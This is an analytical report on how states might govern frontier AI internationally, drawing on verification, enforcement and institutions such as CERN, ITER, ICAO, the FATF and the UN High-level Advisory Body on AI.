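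The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their second essay, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), follows this argument with a model of governance. Martin's earlier *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* argues that only credible, binding commitments made in advance can hold competitors back, and that middle powers should adopt rule-bound national regulation while they wait for a treaty.

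Their claim about rationality is true of the stag hunt if each side trusts the other to stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, a binding commitment would need penalties as well as inspectors. Neither government has accepted such a commitment. The AI dialogue they agreed on in September 2026 has no verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out.

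### General-purpose and privately built

Hatz finds that critics of the nuclear analogy often object that AI is a general-purpose technology developed by private companies. A *Foreign Affairs* article, as summarised by the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika, adds that these companies have strong commercial incentives and move faster than governments can regulate them. Because AI has so many uses, an agency that tried to inspect all of it would have to visit organisations as varied as hospitals, banks and games studios.

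Belfield proposes inspecting only frontier training, which he thinks involves five to ten big companies. This is a good approach as long as frontier training requires huge data centres. Private ownership is less of a problem than it sounds, because the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the 1997 ban on chemical weapons, already inspects private factories. The treaty binds governments, which require companies to admit inspectors. Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, is among those who think this experience applies to AI. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI.

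### Civil and military use

Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is. Reactor fuel usually contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and a bomb needs around 90 per cent. No comparable measurement separates a civilian AI model from a military one, and a model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for an attacker.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar difficulty by banning chemicals for certain purposes. A company may make chlorine to clean drinking water, but nobody may make it for use as a weapon. Inspectors can look for munitions and suspicious quantities of chemicals. A new instruction can switch an AI model from a permitted purpose to a banned one, so a rule like this for AI would be very hard to check.

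Limiting all training above a certain size, regardless of who does it or why, would be simpler. But armed forces would have to open their data centres to inspectors, which they would resist. Nuclear inspection has not solved this problem either. The five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons programmes closed, and other states may withdraw nuclear material from inspection to power submarines. A similar exemption for military AI would give governments an obvious place to hide a forbidden training run.

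### Secrets

Inspections thorough enough to detect cheating may also reveal information that helps a competitor. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a verification scheme for biological weapons partly because it might expose companies' proprietary information. Governments also worry about spying. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence agents had worked within the UN's weapons inspection teams in Iraq.

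The usual reply is that an inspector can check one fact without learning the rest. Under the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. For AI, a machine that both sides had examined could rerun part of a training job in a sealed room and show only whether the result matched the declaration. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls for methods that are "trusted, visible, and confidential".

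Warheads are much easier to cover than software. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's research on nuclear safety cooperation, which found that sharing more complex technologies took more technical contact and trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence even though it had invited METR in, and an inspection team with Chinese and American members would probably see less than METR did, at least at first. An agreement should therefore begin with facts that reveal little sensitive information, such as the number of chips in a building.

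Some American defence analysts object that China would sign an AI treaty and cheat, while courts and the press would hold American companies to it. That is a reason to refuse any agreement without inspection, but it doesn't show that inspection would fail. China could also question whether the United States would stay in the treaty, since it withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

### The veto

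The Security Council could order sanctions against a state that broke an AI treaty, but the United States and China could each veto sanctions against themselves. The UN Charter requires a permanent member (one of the five countries with a veto) to abstain from votes on peacefully settling a dispute it is party to, but still allows it to vote on sanctions and the use of force.

Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, proposed that no country should be able to veto punishment for nuclear violations. The Soviet Union refused, as it could expect to lose most votes in a UN where the United States had more allies. China or the United States might likewise refuse to give up its veto over an AI agency's penalties today if it expected to be outvoted.

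The 2015 Iran deal included a partial way round the veto. If a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help to bring them back. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September over the objections of Russia and China. In principle, the United States and China could accept a snapback against themselves in an AI treaty. But each would be giving its rival the power to start UN sanctions alone, and other countries would struggle to enforce sanctions against either of the world's two largest economies.

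Scher's group at MIRI has considered penalties outside the UN Security Council, from sanctions to destroying the violator's AI infrastructure. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could itself cause a catastrophe, so the threat of such an attack is credible mainly against weaker states.

The arms treaties between the United States and Russia suggest a more realistic arrangement. No higher authority enforced them, and each side protected itself mainly by being able to see what the other was doing and respond. This worked for decades, although Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended the last treaty in 2023. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have to work in much the same way, with each side free to resume training or cut off trade if the other cheated.

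A UN agency could still supply evidence of violations. If no country could veto its board's decisions, the board could announce that a permanent member of the Security Council had broken the rules, and other governments would have more reason to believe the board than the member's rival. These findings would be most useful if both powers wanted to comply with the agreement and needed to know whether the other was complying.

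The Council could also act against smaller states if its permanent members agreed, as it did when it imposed sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. At present few countries other than the United States and China could train a frontier model. If the computing power required keeps falling, many more will be able to build systems as capable as today's, and the United States and China may both want inspectors to visit those countries.

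## Could states pool research or enforce shared standards?

Governments could fund research jointly, or agree on safety standards and restrict business with anyone who ignores them. Either effort could begin with whichever states are willing, whereas an inspectorate for frontier AI would need the consent of the United States and China.

### How CERN gets its members to pay

European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to build accelerators that most of them could not afford alone. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) ties each member's contribution to its net national income, averaged over three years. According to CERN's published list, the 25 members owe a total of 1,232 million Swiss francs in 2026, including 252 million from Germany, 186 million from Britain and 2 million from Estonia.

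Because the formula sets each member's contribution, a member can't quietly offer less and hope that the others will make up the difference. A member that owes more than two years' contributions normally loses its vote, and two-thirds of the members can expel a state that doesn't meet its obligations.

The convention also deals with states that wait for others to build the laboratory. CERN charges latecomers a special contribution towards past construction and uses it to reduce what the other members owe. Suppose five equal states each pay 200 million francs towards an accelerator that costs 1,000 million. A sixth equal state would have paid about 167 million if it had joined at the start, but without the special contribution it could avoid this by joining after the accelerator was finished. If it had to pay the full 167 million on joining, each of the first five would owe about 33 million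 less, and the sixth would gain very little by waiting.

Outsiders can still free ride on the physics, because CERN has to publish its results or make them generally available. In 1993 it also gave away the software for the World Wide Web. For their money, members get a say in what CERN builds, along with jobs, training and contracts for their companies. CERN can withhold these benefits from outsiders, which helps persuade states to fund research that everyone can use.

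Large countries might not accept CERN's terms for AI research. Each CERN member has one vote, and the budget needs two-thirds of the votes cast. On the 2026 figures, the 17 members that pay least could pass a budget over the objections of the other eight, which pay 77 per cent of it. CERN can cap a member's share, but this doesn't give large contributors more votes. Members can also leave, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983.

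### Why ITER fell behind

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Europe pays almost half of its construction costs, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States split the rest equally, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER delays revision of project's timeline*. The members mostly contribute parts instead of money.

Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that ITER was due to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in 2016. The date slipped to 2019, then 2020, then 2025. In 2024 ITER announced that operations would start in 2034. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* explains that the 2025 and 2034 dates are not directly comparable, because the 2025 plan was for a brief, low-energy test and the new one starts with a more complete machine. But ITER also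 postponed its main experiments, with the fuel a power plant would use, from 2035 to 2039.

Part of the trouble came from how the members divided the work. Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, a Romanian account of an article in The Economist, reports that each country insisted on making critical components. Six members supply parts of the magnets, and India and the United States supply parts of the cooling system. Pietro Barabaschi, the head of ITER, says no member's contribution is indispensable but that replacing one can cause delays.

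This arrangement makes the construction schedule a weakest-link good, because the reactor can't start until the last essential part arrives. If each of seven members had a 90 per cent chance of delivering on time, there would be only a 48 per cent chance that all of them did. A laboratory funded in cash can more easily buy a late part from another supplier.

Payment in parts was one of several causes. In a presentation, Becoulet, a senior ITER scientist, also blames quality problems, difficulties with the regulator, the Covid pandemic and unrealistic plans. Construction has gone better lately. 24 Kanal's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула* reported in October 2026 that the last large part of the reactor's core had arrived after 16 years in production. Workers had installed six of the core's nine modules, almost half a year ahead of the 2024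 schedule.

ITER has also kept its rival members together. Russians still work there despite the war in Ukraine, whereas CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024. An AI project that needed both the United States and China might have to accept some of ITER's inefficiency, since each would want to build part of the system itself. But a slow AI project could fall behind private companies, as ITER may fall behind Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American start-up that expects to produce its first plasma by 2027.

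### Three projects with one name

People use "CERN for AI" to mean at least three different projects. One would give poorer states access to computing power, another would do safety research, and a third would build frontier systems jointly.

Computing power is a private good, and the main reason to share it is that poorer countries have little of their own. Sharing can also produce public goods indirectly, for instance if researchers use the chips to test models in languages that developers neglect. Such tests are a summed good, so it makes sense to spread the resources among many countries. "CERN for AI" can also refer to industrial policy. In 2025 the European Commission used the phrase for a plan to build large computing centres where European companies could train models.

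A safety laboratory would produce knowledge, which is closest to a best-shot good, one whose supply depends on the strongest single effort, so it makes sense to concentrate money and talent. CERN's funding rules would suit it well. CERN's annual budget would buy roughly 50,000 advanced chips at $30,000 each, before paying for power, buildings or staff, so a laboratory of that size could run serious experiments. Access to the most capable models would be harder to get, because companies own them. The laboratory would also compete with those companies for researchers, and it might do harm if it drew good safety staff away from where the most dangerous systems are.

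A joint frontier AI project could help states restrain one another, but only if its members closed their own projects. Without a ban on other projects, it would just be another competitor. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

*Racing to the Precipice* models how the number of teams in a race affects the risk of disaster. Suppose that five teams are racing, that each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and that nobody knows how capable any team is. If capability is as important as before, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If three of the teams merge, leaving three in the race, it falls to 33 per cent. If governments add a sixth team instead, it rises to 67 per cent.

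| Project | Main good supplied | Who could block it | Is the UN needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing | Chip time, a private good | Donors, or countries that control chip exports | No, but it could help to allocate access fairly |
| Safety laboratory | Knowledge, close to a best-shot good | Companies that withhold their models | No |
| Joint frontier project | Mutual restraint, if rival projects close | The United States, China or any other capable developer that carries on | Not to start it, but perhaps to reassure excluded states |

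CERN began with a fairly small group of states. Its convention took effect once seven had ratified it, provided that they included Switzerland, the host, and accounted for at least 75 per cent of the contributions. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, helped to bring the founders together but does not run the laboratory. It could likewise help to bring states together for AI safety research.

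### What rivals can safely share

Neither the United States nor China would want to pay for research that helped the other build more powerful AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four dangers in working with a rival. The research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, or reveal secrets about other sensitive technology. The rival might also use the partnership to do damage, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software.

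They judge verification research and shared protocols less difficult for rivals than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations.

| Area | What could go wrong | What rivals could share with less risk |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A partner learns about sensitive hardware or builds in a way to cheat | Openly developed tools for checking specific claims |
| Protocols | A state promotes standards that favour its own companies | Definitions of an AI incident, or general standards for protecting model weights |
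| Infrastructure | Shared computers help to build more capable or harmful systems | Software for running tests |
| Evaluations | Methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities also make it more useful | Tests for bias and false statements, or research on the reliability of tests |

Methods for evaluating models can help developers get better performance from them, because evaluators have to draw out a model's full abilities to learn how much harm it could do. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' results on many tasks. A test for biological weapons skills could also reveal what a government knows about such weapons.

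Verification is different because it can check a developer's claim without adding much to what the developer can do. For example, a tool that confirms how much computing power went into a training run does not make the next run better. Rivals would also be more likely to trust a tool they had built together. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find faults in it, so that neither side could easily hide a way to cheat.

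Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and the United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons. AI researchers also cooperate much more readily than their governments. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American papers in the field had no foreign co-author.

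Bucknall and colleagues do not measure the benefits of cooperation in each area. A shared definition of an incident carries little risk, but it may achieve little if companies don't have to report incidents. Verification research is a better place to start, because the United States and China would need reliable tools before they could agree to limit training, and developing those tools does not commit either country to a limit.

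### The network of safety institutes

Some governments already pool research through their safety institutes. They set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network's ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

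Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found three published joint tests:

- In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot.
- In February 2025 the network tested models in ten languages and examined their cybersecurity skills.
- In July 2025 it tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The United States did not take part.

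The network used these exercises mainly to improve its methods. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the report on the third exercise, says that test results and model capabilities were not the primary focus. In the part on fraud and leaks, two models acted as agents in nine languages while two others judged their behaviour, and people then checked those judgements. This kind of research shows evaluators how far they can rely on automated scoring, but a government can't use it to decide whether to allow a particular model on the market.

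The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model in any of the three. They found none for Canada either, so national wealth doesn't fully explain this division of work. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. To find failures in those languages, a network needs speakers to help design the scoring as well as translate.

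In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and keeping records (UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). Members benefit from following the same guide, so they have little reason to cheat on it. Even so, NIST (2026), the American institute's parent agency, says part of the institute's task in the network is to "advocate for U.S. interests".

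No member can stop the others from working together, so the network doesn't need the UN to continue. But companies can limit what its members learn by refusing access to their models, and the network would lose much of its value if the United States left. Adding China would bring in the other leading country in AI development, but members might then share less about dangerous capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues' findings suggest inviting China to work on protocols and verification first.

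### How aviation standards work

A research network can recommend a test but can't make a company run it. In aviation, governments went further. They met in Chicago in 1944 to write a treaty on civil flight. The United States wanted airlines to compete freely, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and control fares. The governments never settled that dispute and mostly left routes to deals between pairs of countries. But they agreed on technical matters such as weather reports and air traffic control, and created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency.

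ICAO's safety system has four main parts:

1. A council that the member states elect adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. A state that can't meet a standard has to tell the others how its own rules differ.
2. National regulators apply the standards and certify aircraft, airlines and pilots.
3. Countries accept each other's certificates if they meet the international minimum. This is mutual recognition, and it means that a plane doesn't need a new certificate for every country it visits.
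4. ICAO audits the national regulators and publicly identifies serious safety concerns. It does not certify airlines itself.

Members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can refuse entry to foreign airlines, although ICAO itself cannot ground them. In 2015, ICAO flagged Thailand because its regulator had not properly checked airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand set up a new regulator and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017. The United States runs its own assessments of foreign regulators against ICAO standards. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023. Until then, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States, although American airlines could still add flights to Mexico. The downgrade therefore penalized Mexican airlines for their regulator's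 failures and helped their American competitors.

Despite audits, ICAO's figures suggest that the average state has put only about 70 per cent of the required oversight into effect. Flying has still become much safer over the decades, though much of the improvement came from better aircraft and engines.

Mutual recognition also spreads mistakes. The US regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's staff, and other countries relied on its judgement. One of the planes crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. China and many other countries grounded the MAX before the United States did. Governments that accepted an American certificate for an AI model would want to know how much of the testing the developer had done itself, and would need enough expertise to decide when to withdraw their approval.

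Aviation's approach to accidents may be easier to copy. Investigators try to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame, and many countries protect people who report honest mistakes while still punishing gross negligence. AI companies might report more near misses under a similar rule. The rule would need an exception for notifying victims, because Australia needed to know about the Medicare breach whether or not OpenAI was to blame.

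### How the FATF works without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has about 40 members and no founding treaty, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its 40 recommendations.

Experts from other governments review each country's laws and how well they work. If the FATF finds serious weaknesses and the country doesn't fix them in time, it can put the country on its "grey list" with a plan for improvement. The worst cases go on a "black list", which in 2025 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Banks ask more questions about payments to countries on either list, or stop doing business there, because a mistake could cost them a large fine.

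Countries work hard to get off the grey list. Pakistan completed all 34 items on two action plans between 2018 and 2022. By late 2024 the FATF had publicly listed more than 100 countries and territories, and more than 80 of them had made enough reforms to leave the process. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse found that listing made countries quicker to outlaw terrorist financing, and she attributed much of the effect to pressure from banks and investors.

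Countries can write a shared standard into law more easily than they can enforce it. In 2022 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reported that countries had satisfactorily put 76 per cent of its recommendations into law or regulation, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many were much less effective at catching money launderers. An AI standard could have the same weakness if companies were rewarded for publishing safety policies and nobody checked whether they followed them.

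Listing can be very costly. An International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021), *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that gray-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. This figure is uncertain, because other studies found smaller effects or used narrower measures. Banks may also cut off charities and migrant workers who have done nothing wrong. The FATF began studying these side effects in 2021, and in 2024 it changed its criteria so that it would list fewer of the poorest countries.

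The Financial Action Task Force has been gentler with powerful members. In 2016 it rated the United States non-compliant on its rules for revealing who really owns companies, but never put the country on its grey list. A similar list for AI would probably have little effect on the United States or China. It could be more useful against a small country that let developers avoid safety rules or helped smugglers move chips.

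### A standards body run by the industry

In the summer of 2026 Dario Amodei called for a "global standards body" for AI, and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis urged the United States to lead on international standards for frontier models. In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

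Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. FINRA has this power because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and a government regulator approves its rules. Without similar legal backing, an AI company could leave the standards body when a rule became expensive. Voluntary schemes in the American nuclear and chemical industries suggest the same, since the nuclear scheme worked better and was backed by a strong regulator.

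The three companies know more than most governments about testing frontier models, so they could probably write useful standards quickly. But they could also write them to favor themselves. A fixed testing cost of $20 million would be trivial for Google but might keep a small competitor out of the market. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has objected that the body could become a cartel. Governments could reduce this risk by giving smaller companies and outside experts seats on the board, and by keeping the right to reject its rules.

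Any leading company could weaken a voluntary standards body by staying out, and competition authorities could object if the body restricted when members released their products. An American organisation would also have no authority over Chinese developers. The companies could start such a body without the UN, but other governments would be more likely to adopt its standards if they had a say in them.

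### Could middle powers make companies comply?

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists 22 political leaders who endorsed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and South Africa. The leaders want mandatory tests before release, independent evaluations, common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and support verification. The statement is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

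Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers back such demands by making access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's summary of their article. They mention India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and members of the European Union. If the whole EU took part, these countries would account for nearly 30 per cent of the world economy, slightly more than the United States.

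Suppose that a new model earns its developer steady profits for a year before a better one replaces it, and that 30 per cent of those profits come from the coalition's markets. The coalition will exclude the company if it releases the model anywhere before the tests are finished. A two-month delay would cost the company 17 per cent of its profits, so it would do better to wait. A six-month delay would cost it half, so it would do better to release the model early and lose the coalition's markets. The longest delay it would accept is about three and a half months, or less than two if the coalition's markets supplied only 15 per cent of its profits.

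The threat of losing market access is therefore strong enough to get companies to accept tests and audits, but probably not a long pause. Companies have responded to earlier rules in roughly this way. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country, and OpenAI restored it within about a month after making some fairly cheap privacy changes. In 2024, however, Meta withheld some of its new models from the European Union because it considered the rules too unpredictable.

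The coalition would need to examine the company as well as the product, since the agent that breached the Medicare portal was never on sale. It could make sales conditional on audits of how a company trains, secures and uses its models internally, much as aviation regulators certify both an airline's operations and its planes. The coalition would have much less influence over models that anyone can download, because their developers may earn little from the countries where people use them.

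Members of the coalition would also be tempted to leave. A country that admitted untested models would get them sooner, and it would still benefit from the tests if the rest of the coalition was large enough to make companies run them. As in a climate club, the members would need to put countries that left at a disadvantage. Shared testing laboratories, which LaForge and Orr also recommend, could help if only members could use them.

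A more serious difficulty is that the United States could retaliate. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. The FATF and aviation audits work partly because the United States, with its huge market, helps enforce them. In AI, the country with the largest market is also home to most of the companies the coalition wants to restrain. Countries that depend on American chips, cloud computing or military protection might give in. The coalition would be safer if it asked for tests that American companies had already said they could accept, and applied the same rules to its own developers and China's.

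No country has a veto over such a coalition, and the members could form it without the UN. They might still want help from an international standards body. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments must base technical requirements on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a country that used a recognised AI test would find it easier to defend its rule against a trade complaint. The UN's International Telecommunication Union or the independent International Organization for Standardization could write such a standard. Bucknall and colleagues warn that states and companies already use such bodies to promote their own interests.

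The UN can also extend a standard beyond the countries that wrote it. In 2005 the Security Council strongly urged all UN members to follow the FATF's recommendations, which a small group of mostly rich countries had drafted. The United States and China could each veto a binding Security Council resolution on AI standards, but neither could veto a General Assembly recommendation that states adopt the coalition's tests.

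## How did the UN's advisory body choose among models, and was its method sound?

In October 2023, António Guterres asked his High-level Advisory Body on AI how the world should govern the technology. Its members considered scientific panels, nuclear inspectors, shared laboratories and the bodies behind aviation and financial standards as models. In September 2024, they recommended a scientific panel and six other measures, but declined to recommend an agency with inspectors.

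### The mandate and the members

The terms of reference in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) gave the members until the end of 2023, about nine weeks after Guterres convened them, to analyse the options for governing AI internationally. They had until 31 August 2024 to submit a second report, in which they could recommend the functions, form and timetable of a new international agency. The terms also required them to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". An agency with power over AI developers would limit those prerogatives, so this requirement made it harder for the members to recommend one.

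Guterres chose 38 members from government nominations and a public call for candidates, and a member secretary brought the total to 39. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then in charge of AI policy in the Spanish government, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Mira Murati of OpenAI and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft were also members. They understood the technology, but they were helping to decide whether to recommend an inspectorate for their own employers. Both reports express a majority consensus and do not show which members favoured which options, so outsiders can't tell whether this conflict of interest affected the result.

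The members were at least willing to disagree with Guterres, who had appointed them. He and his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had both supported calls for a global agency, according to *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* (Nabil, 2023). Gill was a member himself, and his office housed the secretariat.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, describes 18 expert discussions with more than 500 participants, over 250 written submissions and an AI risk survey of about 350 people. Consulting this widely is a good way to learn what governments will accept, but it is less useful for learning whether an inspector could find a hidden training run.

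### Functions before institutions

For the interim report, the members reviewed at least eleven existing organisations, from the IPCC to SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment instructions. They decided not to copy any of them and took what they called a "form follows function" approach, which meant agreeing on what work an institution should do before choosing the institution.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI listed seven functions:

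1. Regularly assess where AI is heading and what it will mean for people.
2. Make different countries' rules compatible, within a framework that the UN endorses.
3. Develop and harmonise standards and methods of managing risk.
4. Help people to develop and use AI for economic and social benefit.
5. Cooperate on skills, computing power, data and open models for the UN's development goals.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate the response to emergencies.
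7. Hold governments and companies to agreed norms, which might have to be legally binding.

They also divided the work into 15 smaller functions and estimated how long each would take to set up. Scientific assessments and regular meetings would take 6 to 12 months, joint research and standards 12 to 24, and negotiating new norms 24 to 36. Enforcement, emergency response and verification would each take 36 months. If governments had begun when the interim report came out in December 2023, all three could have been running by December 2026.

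Starting with functions prevents a common confusion, in which people who want different things seem to be calling for the same global AI organisation. Nabil points out that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted an AI body like CERN, which is a laboratory, while Sam Altman wanted one like the IAEA, which is an inspectorate.

But a list of functions doesn't show which institution to choose. The fifth function covers both open models, a public good, and computing power, a private one. The seventh could involve anything from an annual questionnaire to inspectors in data centres. To choose, the members also needed to know how well existing institutions performed each function.

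### What the interim report left out

Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) objected in *AI Global Governance* that the interim report named these institutions as examples without analysing how effective they were. Writing for two civil society organisations, Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Non-profit Law (ECNL), they tried to fill the gap by assessing 17 mechanisms themselves.

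They thought CERN was a good model for research because it publishes openly and keeps its decisions fairly independent of governments and companies, though civil society groups have no part in them. They also liked Gavi, a partnership that buys vaccines for poorer countries, for giving civil society a permanent seat on its board. They criticised the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) for relying too much on punishment, which falls hardest on developing countries and vulnerable people. They doubted that any body could hold governments to account if it depended only on the governments' own reports.

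They were especially critical of the IAEA, which the interim report had suggested as an inspiration for reporting AI incidents. They thought that its duties of promoting nuclear energy and policing it could conflict, and that it had responded too slowly to the Fukushima accident in 2011.

Canales and colleagues relied mostly on public documents and a few interviews, and they judged each body by its effects on human rights. This is a reasonable way to assess whether an institution treats people fairly. CERN did well on this measure, but the measure doesn't test whether a similar body could restrain rival AI developers.

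They also reduced the seven functions to four and put them in order: scientific consensus and the monitoring of risks, common standards, access to technology, and accountability and emergency response. Access came third because they wanted institutions that could monitor AI's risks in place before other institutions spread the technology. Accountability came last because it needed the most agreement. That is a good reason to expect it to take longest, but it doesn't justify starting on it last, since the work that takes longest may need to begin first.

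### The seven recommendations

By September 2024 the members had chosen forms for some of the functions. The table lists their seven recommendations, and this report adds the last column.

| Recommendation | Main tasks | What it mainly supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Annual reports, quarterly digests and reports on new risks | Knowledge, a public good |
| Policy dialogue | Meetings twice a year to compare rules and share serious incidents voluntarily | Coordination |
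| Standards exchange | A register of definitions and standards, and a search for gaps | Coordination |
| Capacity network | Training, computing power and data through regional centres | Mostly private goods |
| Global fund | Money and donated resources for countries that lack computing power, data or testing tools | Mostly private goods |
| Data framework | Shared principles and model contracts for training data | Coordination |
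| AI office | A small UN staff to support the other six and advise the Secretary-General | Coordination within the UN |

Several of these proposals meet real needs. The main international bodies had issued 117 AI standards by mid-2024, up from 3 in 2018, but had not agreed on definitions of basic words such as "safety" and "transparency". A register could help with that, and governments would have little reason to cheat on it. The panel and the dialogue would include countries that had joined none of the main AI initiatives outside the UN.

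But none of the seven recommendations would stop anyone from doing anything. The closest is sharing incidents at the policy dialogue, but this is voluntary, so a company or government that would rather keep quiet has no extra reason to report. The recommendations cover knowledge, coordination and help for poorer countries fairly well, but leave out containment and mutual restraint.

### Why they declined an agency

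In paragraph 181 of its final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI gave two reasons for its choice. Its consultations had shown that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". The members added that they had considered what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

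The first reason is about whether an agency is needed, and the second is about whether governments would pay for one. The first is a strange reason for the members to give. Their terms of reference had invited them to examine an agency's functions, form and timetable, so replying that nobody had made the case for one left their job unfinished.

They had also chosen to focus on near-term risks. An inspectorate's main purpose would be to deal with more extreme dangers, such as AI that nobody could control, so the members gave least attention to the risks that would do most to justify creating one. In their defence, those risks were more speculative in 2024 than in 2026, and 39 people with such different views might never have agreed on how likely such dangers were.

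The evidence on governments' willingness to create new institutions was stronger. In its feedback on the interim report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, the US government called any proposal for new processes, panels, funds or other mechanisms premature and preferred to strengthen existing UN institutions. It also warned that an AI panel might be counterproductive, because AI research lacked the degree of scientific consensus that the IPCC had started with.

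The members recommended a panel and a fund despite American opposition, so they did not treat that opposition as decisive. It makes sense to treat an agency differently, because a panel can publish useful reports without the US government's approval, whereas an inspectorate that can't enter American data centres would miss most frontier development. The members did not make this argument, and relied instead on a more general judgement that large international institutions are difficult to build.

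### What they took from older institutions

The final report ends by discussing what a future agency might look like. Box 16 draws lessons from earlier institutions, and the paragraphs before it explain why some of the comparisons are imperfect.

| Institution | What the members learned from it | Where they thought the comparison broke down |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments need a shared scientific understanding before they can agree on policy | Nothing specific |
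| ICAO | Experts from industry and government can write standards that countries enforce by restricting market access | Civil and military uses of AI are harder to separate than those of aircraft |
| FATF | Peer review and reputation can enforce standards without a treaty | Nothing specific |
| Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 | A small group of officials can watch for risks to a whole system | Nothing specific |
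| IAEA | Inspections can work alongside help with peaceful technology | Nuclear work involves specific materials, and states control much of it |
| CERN | Countries can pool money, talent and equipment | AI needs a more distributed approach than physics experiments |

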